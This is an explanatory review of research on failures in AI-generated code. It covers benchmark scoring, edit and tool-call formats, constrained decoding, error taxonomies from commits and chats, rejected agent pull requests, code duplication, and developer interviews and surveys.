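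The University of Waterloo's press release *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* describes a benchmark of structured output. For that benchmark, *StructEval*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to produce or convert files in 18 formats, from JSON to vector graphics. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 76.02 out of 100.

The headline treats this average as a success rate, but the benchmark gives partial credit. For text formats such as JSON, the score is:

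score = 0.2 × valid syntax + 0.8 × share of required elements present

A valid JSON file with seven of ten required elements scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. A model that always produced such files would average 0.76, and so would a model that got 76% of its files completely right and produced nothing usable in the rest. For web pages and graphics, 70% of the score depends on another model's answers to questions about the resulting image.

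Most models scored above 90% when writing JSON, HTML, CSV, Markdown and YAML. Less common formats, such as TOML and the diagram language Mermaid, lowered the averages. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that current models struggle with a simple JSON wrapper, especially since the tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

Extraction also affected these scores. The prompt required models to put their output between begin and end markers, without code fences. Phi-3 mini, the weakest model, often got the end marker slightly wrong when converting TOML to YAML, and lost points for it.

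### Edits and tool calls

When the code already exists, the model doesn't have to return a whole file. An edit format lets it describe only the change. In the version of unified diffs that Aider uses, the shop's error type could change like this:

```diff
@@ ... @@
     if customer.balance + total > customer.credit_limit:
-        raise ValueError("Credit limit exceeded")
+        raise OrderRejected("credit limit exceeded")
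```

The software searches the file for the unmarked line and the minus line together, then replaces them with the unmarked line and the plus line. Prose around the edit is usually harmless because the software applies only the edit.

An edit typically fails when the model misquotes the lines to be replaced, for instance by leaving out a comment. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes several fallbacks, such as allowing for different indentation or splitting a large edit into smaller ones. Without them, editing errors increased ninefold on the 133 exercises. If a file contains similar passages, however, looser matching can put the edit in the wrong one. Having the model replace whole functions helps, since a longer passage is less likely to occur twice. When the model wasn't told to do this, Aider had 30% to 50% more editing errors.

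Coding agents usually send their edits as tool calls. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that a tool call is still text. The model writes the tool's name and arguments in a format it learned in training, and the surrounding program checks them before it makes the edit.

Newer models aren't always better at following a tool's edit format. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to edits in a coding tool called Pi. In the calls he inspected, the old and new code was correct, but Pi rejected the edit because of the extra field. Opus 4.8 made this error about 20% of the time in one long session, but a fresh request for a single edit didn't trigger it. Older Claude models didn't make the error.

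Ronacher suspects the newer models were trained in Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code silently drops unknown fields, so a model would get no penalty for adding them. His explanation is plausible, but he had no access to the training, and the evidence comes from one developer's tests of one tool.

Pi could also drop unknown fields, but this can hide a misunderstanding. For example, the invented field `matchCase` may be meant to control how the tool treats capital letters, but the tool would run without that setting. Turning on Anthropic's strict mode stopped the failures in Ronacher's runs.

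### Restricting the model to a grammar

Strict modes usually rely on grammar-restricted decoding. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token t is:

P_new(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u), summed over every token u in A

Suppose a model has just finished the new text of an edit and gives a probability of 0.8 to a closing brace and 0.2 to a comma, which would begin another field. If the format allows no more fields, the comma's probability drops to 0 and the brace's rises to 1. The invented fields Ronacher described appeared at this point, after a long string of code.

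The same method can enforce a programming language's grammar, but that doesn't necessarily keep prose out. In Python, `Sure` is a valid variable name, and `Sure, here is the` is a valid pair made up of `Sure` and the comparison `here is the`. The grammar blocks the next word, "code", but by then the model has started a sentence that can't become a useful program. The software allows this because it checks only whether the next token is legal. A narrower grammar that requires the reply to begin with `def check_credit_limit(` would prevent it.

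JSON grammars have a similar gap, because the code field accepts any string, including "Here is the code:". None of these grammars checks whether the code suits the project, so the model can still use floats where the shop needs `Money`. A reply that reaches its maximum length can also end before the closing brace, and Anthropic's strict mode rejects tool definitions that are too complex.

### A sound order of steps

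It makes sense to begin with the methods that guess least, because a heuristic can damage code that was already clean. For a reply that should contain one Python function, a test harness could work in this order:

1. Save the reply unchanged, and note whether it reached the length limit.
2. If the prompt required JSON, a tool call or an edit format, read the reply by the exact rules of that format. Try repairs only if this fails.
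3. Otherwise, check whether the whole reply is valid Python and defines the expected function. If so, use it as it is.
4. If not, find the fenced blocks by the full Markdown rules, including those for nested fences. Use a block if it is the only one that defines the function.
5. If there is no complete fence, remove known opening phrases, score the lines and trim the end until the code parses.
6. Run the tests, and record which step produced the code.

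The third step handles replies from models that return bare code, such as CodeLlama 13B in Macedo and colleagues' study. Checking for the expected function still matters, because a reply of only "Done" is also valid Python.

The log should record extraction failures separately from wrong code. Extraction has failed if the harness finds no code or several candidates, while the code is wrong if a complete function runs and gives the wrong answer. Code that doesn't parse can belong to either group, so someone has to check a sample against the saved replies.

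Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page describes a benchmark that reports both the pass rate for 225 exercises in six languages and the share of exercises in which the model followed the required edit format.

Suppose a model answers 200 tasks, the harness recovers code from 170 replies, and 136 of those programs pass. The pass rate is 68% of all tasks and 80% of the recovered programs. The first figure is what a user of this set-up would get. The second is a better estimate of how well the model programs, as long as the other 30 replies weren't for unusually hard tasks. Because the harness saved the replies, its developers can improve the extraction and score those 30 again without rerunning the model.

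## What commits, conversations and pull requests record

Developers leave records when AI-generated code goes wrong in their ordinary work. Some commit a fix with a message that attributes the error to the tool, and others link to the chat that produced it. Tufano and colleagues collected both kinds of record, interviewed 20 people, and sorted the problems into 87 types. Studies that start from benchmark programs miss many of these types. The team compared its taxonomy with five earlier ones, each of which covers 19% to 30% of the team's categories.

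### How the team found the mistakes

A commit is a saved change to a project, with a short message by the person who made it. The team searched public GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages that mention a fix, a problem, a cause and one of 17 AI tools close together, as in "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Of the 914 candidates found, 131 were no longer accessible, 68 were duplicates and 485 did not clearly fix AI-generated code. The message "fix bugs by Cursor", for example, could mean that Cursor wrote the bugs or that it found them. The remaining 230 were confirmed fixes.

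The conversations came from ChatGPT links that people had posted on GitHub. The team started with 6,491 and removed those with only one exchange (a message and its reply), more than 19 exchanges, or no code. It then kept only conversations in which ChatGPT apologised or conceded a point, with phrases such as "You're right!". The remaining 299 conversations had 1,863 exchanges, 453 of which concerned a confirmed mistake in the code.

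The interviews added 185 passages about specific problems. The team had recruited the participants, 17 practitioners and three researchers, through personal contacts.

About 39% of all the problems were errors in what the code does, and about 25% were build, syntax or naming errors. Another 12% made the code hard to read or maintain. These are some of the specific types:

| Type of problem | Commits | Exchanges with ChatGPT | Interview passages |
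| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function or attribute that does not exist | 15 | 47 | 6 |
| Wrong path or missing file | 6 | 23 | 0 |
| Incomplete feature | 8 | 27 | 9 |
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Invalid value or placeholder | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Unsuitable algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 |

The mix of failures depends heavily on the source. Unsuitable algorithms are common in the conversations and rare in the commits, probably because few developers commit code whose whole approach is visibly wrong. The conversation column also counts exchanges, so an error that persists across exchanges can appear in it several times.

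Small differences between types mean little because labellers often disagreed. Two labellers chose exactly the same labels only about 40% of the time before they discussed a case. They agreed on the broad category in 65% of commits, 76% of exchanges and 81% of interview passages.

### Project facts that the code contradicts

Missing context probably explains many of the calls to functions that don't exist and some of the wrong paths, since ChatGPT in a browser usually can't open the developer's project. In one commit, a developer corrected a ChatGPT-written command from `./ifdev`, which looks for a program in the current folder, to `ifdev`, which searches the system's usual locations. The right choice depends on how the machine is set up.

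Generated code can also call a function that exists but is the wrong one. In Microsoft's TypeAgent project, Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the code needed `selectChunks()`. A check for undefined names would not have caught this error. The developer first thought only a type was wrong, and in the commit message blamed both Copilot and "my poor review skills".

The best example of misread context comes from a conversation about an F# program. The developer asked for a `Yield` method that sets default values, and ChatGPT wrote it correctly. The developer then asked it to cover more data types. ChatGPT did so but deleted the `Yield` methods, and the developer replied, "You left out all the Yield methods". The model had written that code a few messages earlier, so the code was still available to it unless the software had already cut those messages from the context window.

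In the interviews, 16 of the 20 participants also said that AI tools leave out requested features, and many participants now split large tasks into steps small enough to review.

### Duplicates, placeholders and common patterns

Half of the interviewees mentioned duplicated code. Some of the recorded cases are trivial, such as a statement that Copilot wrote twice in a row or a class that appears twice in one file. The rebuilt `PromptDescriptorViewer` is a better example of a generic implementation, because the project already had a component that did the same job. The taxonomy has separate types for code that ignores an available API and code that departs from the project's original architecture.

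Invalid placeholders have the usual form of a value but the wrong content. One developer's script downloads OpenSSL, an encryption library, and compares the file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with a stored value. Copilot correctly changed the version from 3.5.1 to 3.5.2 but also replaced the stored hash with an invented one. The script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it. A model can't work out a file's hash from its version number, so it needs the correct value or a way to look it up.

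Three interviewees in specialised fields, such as hospital software, said AI tools struggle there because they lack training data. They also said the tools favour common technologies and solutions, and one participant described them as pattern matchers rather than reasoners. These accounts fit the experiments on default choices, but the interviewees' explanation of the cause is an impression.

### Why mixed output is missing

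None of the 87 types covers prose mixed with code. Some cases may be among the 35 "broken statement structure" errors, because a stray sentence in a Python file is a syntax error. A commit message such as "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot" doesn't show whether the tool wrote bad code or the developer pasted in too much of the reply.

The study's methods were also unlikely to find prose mixed with code. An explanation above the code causes no problem in a chat, so it would not prompt an apology from ChatGPT. A developer who copies the explanation into a file will usually notice it before committing.

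When a program reads the replies, developers would naturally fix the problem by improving the extraction code. The commit message might be "strip Markdown fences from reply", which the search would miss because it mentions neither a bug nor an AI tool. A missing category is therefore only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

### How much of the fault lies in the prompt

Tufano and colleagues also recorded why a problem happened when the conversation or interview made this clear:

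| Assigned cause | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gets lost in a long conversation | 28 | 15% |
| The model invents APIs | 27 | 15% |
| The model ignores instructions | 24 | 13% |
| Six other causes on the model's side | 37 | 20% |
| The prompt leaves out requirements | 43 | 23% |
| The prompt is ambiguous | 24 | 13% |
| The prompt gives wrong instructions | 3 | 2% |

The model was at fault in 116 of the 186 cases (62%) and the prompt in 70 (38%), so the counts don't support the claim that half of the fault lies in the prompt.

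However, "invents APIs" describes the error more than its cause. A model may invent a function name because nobody gave it the real one. If all 27 of these cases were due to missing context, the share attributed to the prompt would rise to 97 of 186, or 52%. The true split is also uncertain because most of the 638 confirmed problems from the conversations and interviews have no assigned cause.

Getting lost in a conversation and ignoring instructions are both forms of context misreading, and together they make up 28% of the cases. Incomplete requirements, at 23%, most closely match missing context. An agent with access to the project might have found some of the missing facts itself, so these shares may differ for newer tools.

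### Why no failure rate follows

Tufano and colleagues can count the errors that developers blame on AI tools, but they can't calculate an error rate because nobody recorded how much AI-generated code caused no trouble. For example, if developers blame each of two tools in 100 commits, but one tool wrote 1,000 functions and the other wrote 100,000, their rates of blamed errors are 10% and 0.1%.

The error counts are also incomplete, since developers fix many mistakes without mentioning AI. Problems with generated tests, for example, appeared in only two commits but in 11 interview passages.

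Selecting conversations in which ChatGPT apologised misses mistakes it did not apologise for. The team read 30 conversations of suitable length without an apology and found relevant mistakes in two. If that share held for the roughly 3,600 conversations of suitable length that the later filters removed, about 240 of them would contain a relevant mistake. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two cases and some of the removed conversations contain no code.

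The list of types is much more reliable than the counts. In the first 100 commits, the team found a new type for every 6 commits it read, but in the last batch of conversations it found only one for every 88 exchanges. It found no new types in the 30 conversations without apologies or in 30 extra conversations that were over the length limit.

### Why maintainers reject agents' changes

Pull requests do have a known total. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can discuss and then merge into the project or close. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects merged 71% of them, ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex.

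In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) matched 567 pull requests written with Claude Code to 567 treated as human-written, by the same developers in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code group and 91.0% of the human group. The gap is only approximate, because the human group may include some undeclared AI-written code and the Claude Code group contained more refactoring and testing.

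A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the code was bad. Three teams read rejected pull requests by hand, including Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*:

| Study | Rejected pull requests | No review or visible reason | Fault in the code | Other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 41% | 24% | 36% |
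| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | 36% | 31% |

The proportions differ partly because the teams selected and labelled cases differently. For example, Peralta and colleagues left out pull requests that no person had commented on. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports an even higher share of pull requests without clear feedback, at 67.9%.

The other reasons often have little to do with the agent. In 142 of Ehsani and colleagues' cases, another pull request already covered the same work. They call these "duplicate PRs", but the count doesn't measure duplicated code. Some pull requests existed only to trigger automatic checks, and nobody meant to merge them.

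Watanabe and colleagues describe two rejections that look like generic implementations. One pull request bypassed the project's method of converting objects into a storable form, and another added something that the project's themes could already do. Only three of the 33 rejections with a known or partly known reason were for a poor or needlessly complex design.

Rejections probably understate the problem, because maintainers can fix code that doesn't fit and then merge it. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers asked for changes or made their own in 15.4% of merged pull requests. The changes usually concerned missing tests, the set-up of automatic checks or project conventions, and seldom the main function of the code. Watanabe and colleagues found later commits in 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests, but they also counted changes that the author made without a reviewer's involvement.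 The rate for people's pull requests was only slightly lower, at 41.5%.

### What reviewers say about existing code

One agent changed a file in a note-taking project, and the reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, wrote software to find such comments. It searches the project, as it was before the change, for the names in each comment.

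Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named existing code or files outside the change. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched by chance. The software also misses a lot. In a checked sample of comments on agents' work, about 82% of its matches were right, but it found only 59% of the true references. Correcting for both errors gives a rate of about 9%:

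6.5% × 0.82 / 0.59 ≈ 9%

In about two thirds of the confirmed references to existing code on agents' pull requests, the reviewer directed the author to look at, reuse, follow or update something. The rest mentioned existing code for other reasons, so not all of these comments point out a failure to reuse code.

Such references are more common in larger projects. The odds rise by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in code files, so a share of 5% would become about 6.6%. Human authors also receive these comments, and Farrag found no robust difference between humans and agents in how the rate rises with project size. Many of the agents' pull requests come from the accounts of developers who know the project well, which may reduce any difference.

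In *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), Huang, Jaisri and colleagues used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work showed more joy and sadness, and less anger and disgust, than comments on people's work. Explicit distrust of AI seems to be a rare reason for rejection, since Watanabe and colleagues found it in only one of 92 cases.

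### Whether duplicated code builds up

Huang and colleagues also measured redundancy in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents. Their software compares every new function with every existing one and scores the whole pull request by the single highest similarity it finds. Pull requests from agents averaged 0.29, compared with 0.15 for those from people.

A pull request with more new functions has more chances to get a high score, and two similar functions aren't necessarily duplicates. The difference also comes from a single project. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less watchful, so they miss duplicates. But they didn't check how reviewers responded to the redundant functions, so the friendly comments are weak evidence for that explanation.

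Studies of whole projects find little change in code duplication. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The share of duplicated lines rose by an estimated 7% (for example, from 5% to about 5.4% of the code). The margin of error runs from a 2% fall to a 17% rise, so the data are compatible with no effect. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases were statistically significant.

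*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 long-lived projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. By 2026, all of them showed traces of coding agents. The median share of duplicated lines in those three years was 6.4%, 6.25% and 6.35% in Java, and 3.35%, 4.3% and 3.55% in Python. The changes were not significant in either language, and common warning signs of poor design became about 7% less frequent. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) also found no broad decline in quality, as measured by bug fixes, testing and automatic checks, after open-source projects adopted AI.

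Averages over a whole project can hide a problem in its new code. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines, 6% of them duplicated, and grows by 12% in two years, about the typical rate for the Java projects. If the new code has twice as much duplication as the old, the overall share rises only to 6.6%:

(6,000 + 1,440) / 112,000 ≈ 6.6%

A change that small would be hard to detect in 50 projects that vary as much as these.

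Marchezan and colleagues also give an example from after agents arrived, in which two nearly identical functions look up a workspace's ID, one in the main code and one in the tests. But they found similar duplication in a project from 2021, where two files contained almost the same deletion code. People duplicate code too, so individual examples can't show that agents made the problem worse.

### Applications built from scratch

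The dilution problem disappears when AI writes the whole project. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor to build ten applications averaging 16,965 lines of code, with people guiding the work one feature at a time. The applications scored 91% on average in manual checks of their functions, but duplicated code was among the most common design problems. The team didn't have people build the same applications, so the result doesn't show whether Cursor duplicates more code than a human programmer would.

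In January 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, published a comparison of Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. The researchers had built more than 15 applications with these tools, in tests up to November 2025, and written down every failure they noticed. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, several of which match those in Tufano and colleagues' records:

| Pattern | Example |
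| --- | --- |
| Repeated code | Two functions each contain the same set-up for an outside service |
| Poor awareness of the codebase | The agent confuses components, or writes its own version of a standard algorithm |
| Failed connections to outside services | The agent uses a placeholder key and doesn't ask for a real one |
| Errors in data management | The agent looks up a ticket by the wrong one of its two ID numbers |
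| Wrong business rules | A 10% discount for orders over $40 applies only to single items over $40 |

The discount is a clear misreading of a requirement if the developer stated the rule that way. The home-made algorithm, which calculates how many single-character edits separate two strings, is harder to judge. DAPLab would have preferred an existing library, but in a small project a short function may be a reasonable alternative to another dependency.

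DAPLab's table marks which patterns appeared with which tool but gives no counts or rates, so a tool that failed once could get the same mark as one that failed 50 times. Claude and Cline both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are not independent tests of different models.

DAPLab also reports, again without figures, that agents failed more often as the number of files grew. Farrag's data partly fit this, since reviewers point to existing code more often in larger projects. But they do so for human authors too, so some of the difficulty probably comes from project size itself.

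## What developers say in interviews and surveys

Commits and pull requests rarely record what a developer told the model beforehand, so researchers have to ask developers directly. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Ullrich and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners from 14 companies, whom they found through their own network. Thirteen were developers or team leads, in fields from banking to virtual reality. Each described how they normally turn a requirement into code, and then how they do it with a model.

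The researchers used these statements to build a theory of the order in which developers work and the information they put into prompts. One researcher marked 179 quotations as "in-vivo codes", which label an idea in the speaker's own words, and grouped similar ones into themes. The team dropped any theme that didn't recur in different interviews. This filters out personal quirks, but also any real problem that only one company has.

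The paper's main finding is that requirements, as companies usually write them, are too abstract to use as prompts. A developer of health software had asked ChatGPT for a command interface for a multimeter, a device that measures voltage and current. The request came straight from the list of requirements, and the developer had "never actually had anything ready to use come out of it". The request didn't specify how the rest of the software would call the interface or what format the readings should have. Missing context is therefore the most likely problem, though the developer's recollection can't confirm it.

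Developers first break a requirement into programming tasks. The paper calls this unanimous but cites only 12 of the 18 participants. Three of the other six mostly write code by hand and accept the model's completions as they type, so they have less need to describe a task in words. Some participants said they broke down requirements the same way before they had AI tools.

### One user story, step by step

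Most of the participants' requirements were user stories, which describe a feature from the point of view of someone who wants it. For the online shop, the story could be: "As the accountant, I want the shop to reject orders above a customer's credit limit, so that unpaid bills don't pile up." A developer might turn it into four tasks:

1. Add a credit limit to each customer's record.
2. Write `check_credit_limit(customer, total)`.
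3. Call it at checkout, before the shop confirms the order.
4. Test orders just below, exactly on and just above the limit.

The first task requires a starting limit for existing customers, but the story doesn't specify one. If the limit starts at zero, the shop will reject all their orders.

For each task, the developer then asks the model to explain possible solutions, has it generate the code, or writes the code themselves, often combining these. Someone who has never changed the shop's database would probably start the first task by asking questions. The second task is familiar enough that they could have the model generate the code.

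Before generating code, developers select the existing code that matters and add other facts the model needs. The table shows how many participants Ullrich and colleagues cite for each kind of information, with invented examples from the shop:

| Added to the prompt | Participants | In the shop | Could an agent find it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language and libraries | 10 | Python and the shop's web framework | Yes |
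| Business logic and algorithms | 7 | An order exactly on the limit is allowed | Only if somebody wrote it down |
| Unit tests | 5 | The existing checkout tests | Yes, if they exist |
| Infrastructure and deployment | 4 | Where the shop stores its audit log | Often, but not always |
| Interfaces and data formats | 4 | `Money` holds whole cents | Yes |

The team lead who warned of code that is useless "in our context" was talking about the first row. When his team has already chosen a language or framework, he names it in the prompt.

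The finished prompt for the second task might be:

```text
Write check_credit_limit(customer, total) in Python.
All amounts are Money objects, in whole cents.
Reject the order if customer.balance + total is above
customer.credit_limit. An order exactly on the limit is allowed.
To reject, call audit("order_rejected", customer.id, total),
then raise OrderRejected.
The attached file defines Money, OrderRejected and audit().
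```

This would prevent most of the mistakes in the generic version of the function, but the prompt is longer than the four lines of Python it is meant to produce.

### When a precise prompt stops paying off

A developer of service-management software described this trade-off in the interviews. A completely specific prompt gets the right result, "but then I don't need the AI either". What matters is the total time spent on writing the prompt and fixing the code. Suppose the developer could write the credit check by hand in 10 minutes:

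| Prompt | Writing it | Fixing the code | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user story alone | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 16 minutes |
| The task and the project facts | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Every line of the function in words | 12 minutes | 0 minutes | 12 minutes |

With these invented figures, the vaguest and the most precise prompts both take longer than writing the function by hand. The best level of detail will vary with the task, and Ullrich and colleagues do not say how to find it.

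Developers can save time on detailed prompts by reusing information. If a developer spends 10 minutes writing down how the shop handles money, errors and logging, and 50 later tasks use that text, the writing takes 12 seconds per task. Four participants used prompt templates, and two had set up assistants with standing information. None documented their prompts for later reference, although one went back to old chats when a similar problem came up.

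### Whether agents can do the decomposition

Ullrich and colleagues conclude that requirements work remains essential, and that models are still far from building software from a domain expert's wishes alone. This conclusion combines the claim that someone or something has to break down the requirement and collect the project's facts with the claim that a skilled person has to do it.

Agents weaken the second claim considerably. Eight of the 18 participants used only a chat window, where they typically had to paste in any project code themselves. One team lead said the model "simply doesn't know" which functions already exist. An agent can search for them and find much of the other information in the table. Even at the time, three participants suggested that a model could draft the list of tasks for the developer to edit.

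*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan et al., 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, about their use of AI coding assistants, and observed 14 developers building a small web application with their own AI tools. In the survey, 82.8% said they often split complex tasks into smaller prompts. In the sessions, developers often kept their plan in a project file, such as `PLAN.md`, and sometimes the agent wrote it. One senior developer said that for large projects, Claude usually handles each planned feature from the code to the pull request, and he then checks the result by hand.

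Developers still break work down when they use agents, but they no longer do all of the decomposition themselves. The survey doesn't show that decomposition is necessary, because people may keep doing it out of habit. The more often respondents did it, the less often they reported accepting confident-sounding answers without much checking (ρ = −0.40), but that measures their caution, not how well the code fits the project. A direct test would give agents the same user stories with and without a task list, then count the errors about project facts in the resulting code.

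The first claim holds up better. In *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) argue that prompts are informal requirements documents. They say a prompt can state what the software should do, make general choices such as the technology, and give specific instructions for the code. The shop's prompt does all three by stating the credit rule, choosing Python and naming `OrderRejected`. This is a vision paper, so it offers a way to think about prompts more than evidence about them, but it helps explain what an agent can take over. An agent can find `OrderRejected` and Python in the project, but the credit rule and the shop's unwritten exception for schools have to come from a person, or from something a person wrote.

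### Lost context and edits that went too far

*LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 professional developers, conducted between March and July 2023. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT. Five described problems with the limited context window, such as a model losing important facts later in a conversation. One developer worked around this by starting a new chat with the original request and everything learned so far. Nine participants started new chats when they were unhappy with the answers.

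Five participants also said that models struggled to take in context or to make a limited change. One had asked ChatGPT to correct a small piece of code, and "it would change all of the code". This resembles the conversation in which ChatGPT deleted the `Yield` methods. Today's coding agents usually use an edit format, which makes such rewrites less likely, so these complaints are a poor guide to how often current tools rewrite too much. An agent can still edit more files than it should.

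Participants disagreed about how much to tell the model. Nine stressed the value of context, but another found that in software work, extra context confused ChatGPT more. Two had switched from specific prompts to broader ones because these worked better for them. According to the paper's abstract, developers got the best results from clear, well-defined problems, but the interview evidence is more mixed.

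Thirteen of the 16 deliberately left out some context, replacing project details with general descriptions or similar cases, mainly to protect confidential information. If the shop's developer did this, the prompt might ask for a function that "compares two amounts and reports an error", and the model would be unlikely to use `Money` or `OrderRejected`. A company could solve this without a better model by approving a tool for use with its code.

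Fifteen participants adapted generated code before adding it to their projects. One compared this to using an answer from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He kept the logic but followed the project's existing structure and names. These developers treated a generic implementation as a normal first draft. It counts as a failure only if nobody adapts it before using it, which may happen when an agent edits the project directly.

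### What the large surveys asked

Stack Overflow runs the largest surveys, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells companies a product that supplies their internal knowledge to AI tools. About 49,000 people took part in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), and 31,476 answered a question about problems they had encountered with AI tools. They could choose more than one answer. The most common answer, chosen by 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time.

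"Almost right" could describe the shop's floats, its `ValueError` or an ordinary bug unrelated to the project, so the figure doesn't measure how often models misread context or write generic implementations. The list had no option for missing context or for code that ignores a team's conventions. Stack Overflow calls "almost right" code the biggest frustration, but respondents were asked which problems they had met, not which bothered them most.

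The total also includes the 23.5% who said they don't use AI tools regularly. Among everyone else, the share who chose "almost right" was between 56% (42.5 / 76.5, if all of that 23.5% chose it) and 86% (66 / 76.5, if none did).

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses, reports that the share of people with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year, but the question had changed. In 2025, people chose from a scale that ran from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026, they could say that they trust the output when they can easily verify it, which 48% did, or only for low-risk work. Someone who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could easily pick one of these answers and count as trusting, so the increase is weak evidence that the code has improved.

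Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 85% of respondents named project goals and requirements among the best sources of trusted context, and 73% named code and documentation. This agrees with the interviews by Ullrich and colleagues, in which code alone wasn't enough context. The survey figures don't show how often a model lacked these sources.

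Most AI users in the survey (67%) generate code in areas they already know, where they should be able to notice that the shop uses `audit()` instead of `print()`. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by a training company, reports that 49.7% use AI to understand a new codebase. Someone new to the code is much less likely to spot a generic implementation.

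Smaller academic studies address the three failures more directly. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (2025) analyses user reviews of coding assistants. Only 38% of the reviews that mention how well a tool finds and keeps relevant context are positive. The paper concludes that the tools understand code well once they have the context, and that the main problem is getting and keeping it. But reviewers may underestimate how often tools misread context, because they usually can't see whether a tool ignored a fact in its prompt.

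*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 57 practitioners, 13 of whom reported little or no gain in productivity. One reason they gave was that AI can write boilerplate, the standard code that many projects share, but not custom or complex logic. This is consistent with LLMs producing generic implementations, but it comes from a minority of a small group.

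### Why "at least once" is not a rate

In Latif and colleagues' survey, 99.1% of respondents had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This sounds alarming, but even a low error rate can produce such a figure. If a developer accepts 500 pieces of code and each has a 1% chance of containing a subtle bug, the chance of at least one bug is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

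The survey answers don't distinguish this developer from one who accepts 50 pieces of code, each with a 10% chance of a problem, and so has about a 99.5% chance of at least one. The total amount of accepted code is unknown, as it was for the commits Tufano and colleagues studied.

Latif and colleagues recruited through professional networks and Facebook groups for software engineers, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer. A larger sample doesn't remove this problem. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which uses Stack Overflow's survey figures, warns that the survey's respondents also chose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide.

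Developers are a better source than their code for the reasons behind their decisions, which the code often doesn't show. One junior developer in the Bangladeshi study accepted code he doubted because discarding it would have wasted the tokens he had paid for. In a commit, this would look the same as carelessness or misplaced trust. A cheaper model could change his decision even if a more capable one might not.

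Developers' opinions of a tool can differ from what happens when they use it. One developer with more than 14 years of experience said that AI was best suited to creating a project's initial folders and files. In his session, he then spent longer reorganising the folders it had made than others spent creating theirs by hand.

Surveys also miss practices that their questions don't cover. Latif and colleagues' questionnaire had no item on shared instruction files, yet writing down a team's conventions came up as a topic with 11 of the 14 developers they observed. One team started with separate files for each member and later combined them into shared "skills", sets of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work.

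Ready-made skills can make generated code fit a project worse. A survey respondent who tried public skills got "wrong folder layout, unfamiliar component style, and inconsistent naming". The same respondent said that custom skills, based on the team's own structure and review standards, made a colleague ten times faster, but this is a single second-hand figure.

Their teams' skills also helped two developers when the researchers asked participants to explain or change part of the application they had just built. The two had written almost none of their code, but the skills had made the agent use familiar structures, so they found the right place as quickly as participants who had written everything by hand. Three others couldn't find it at all.
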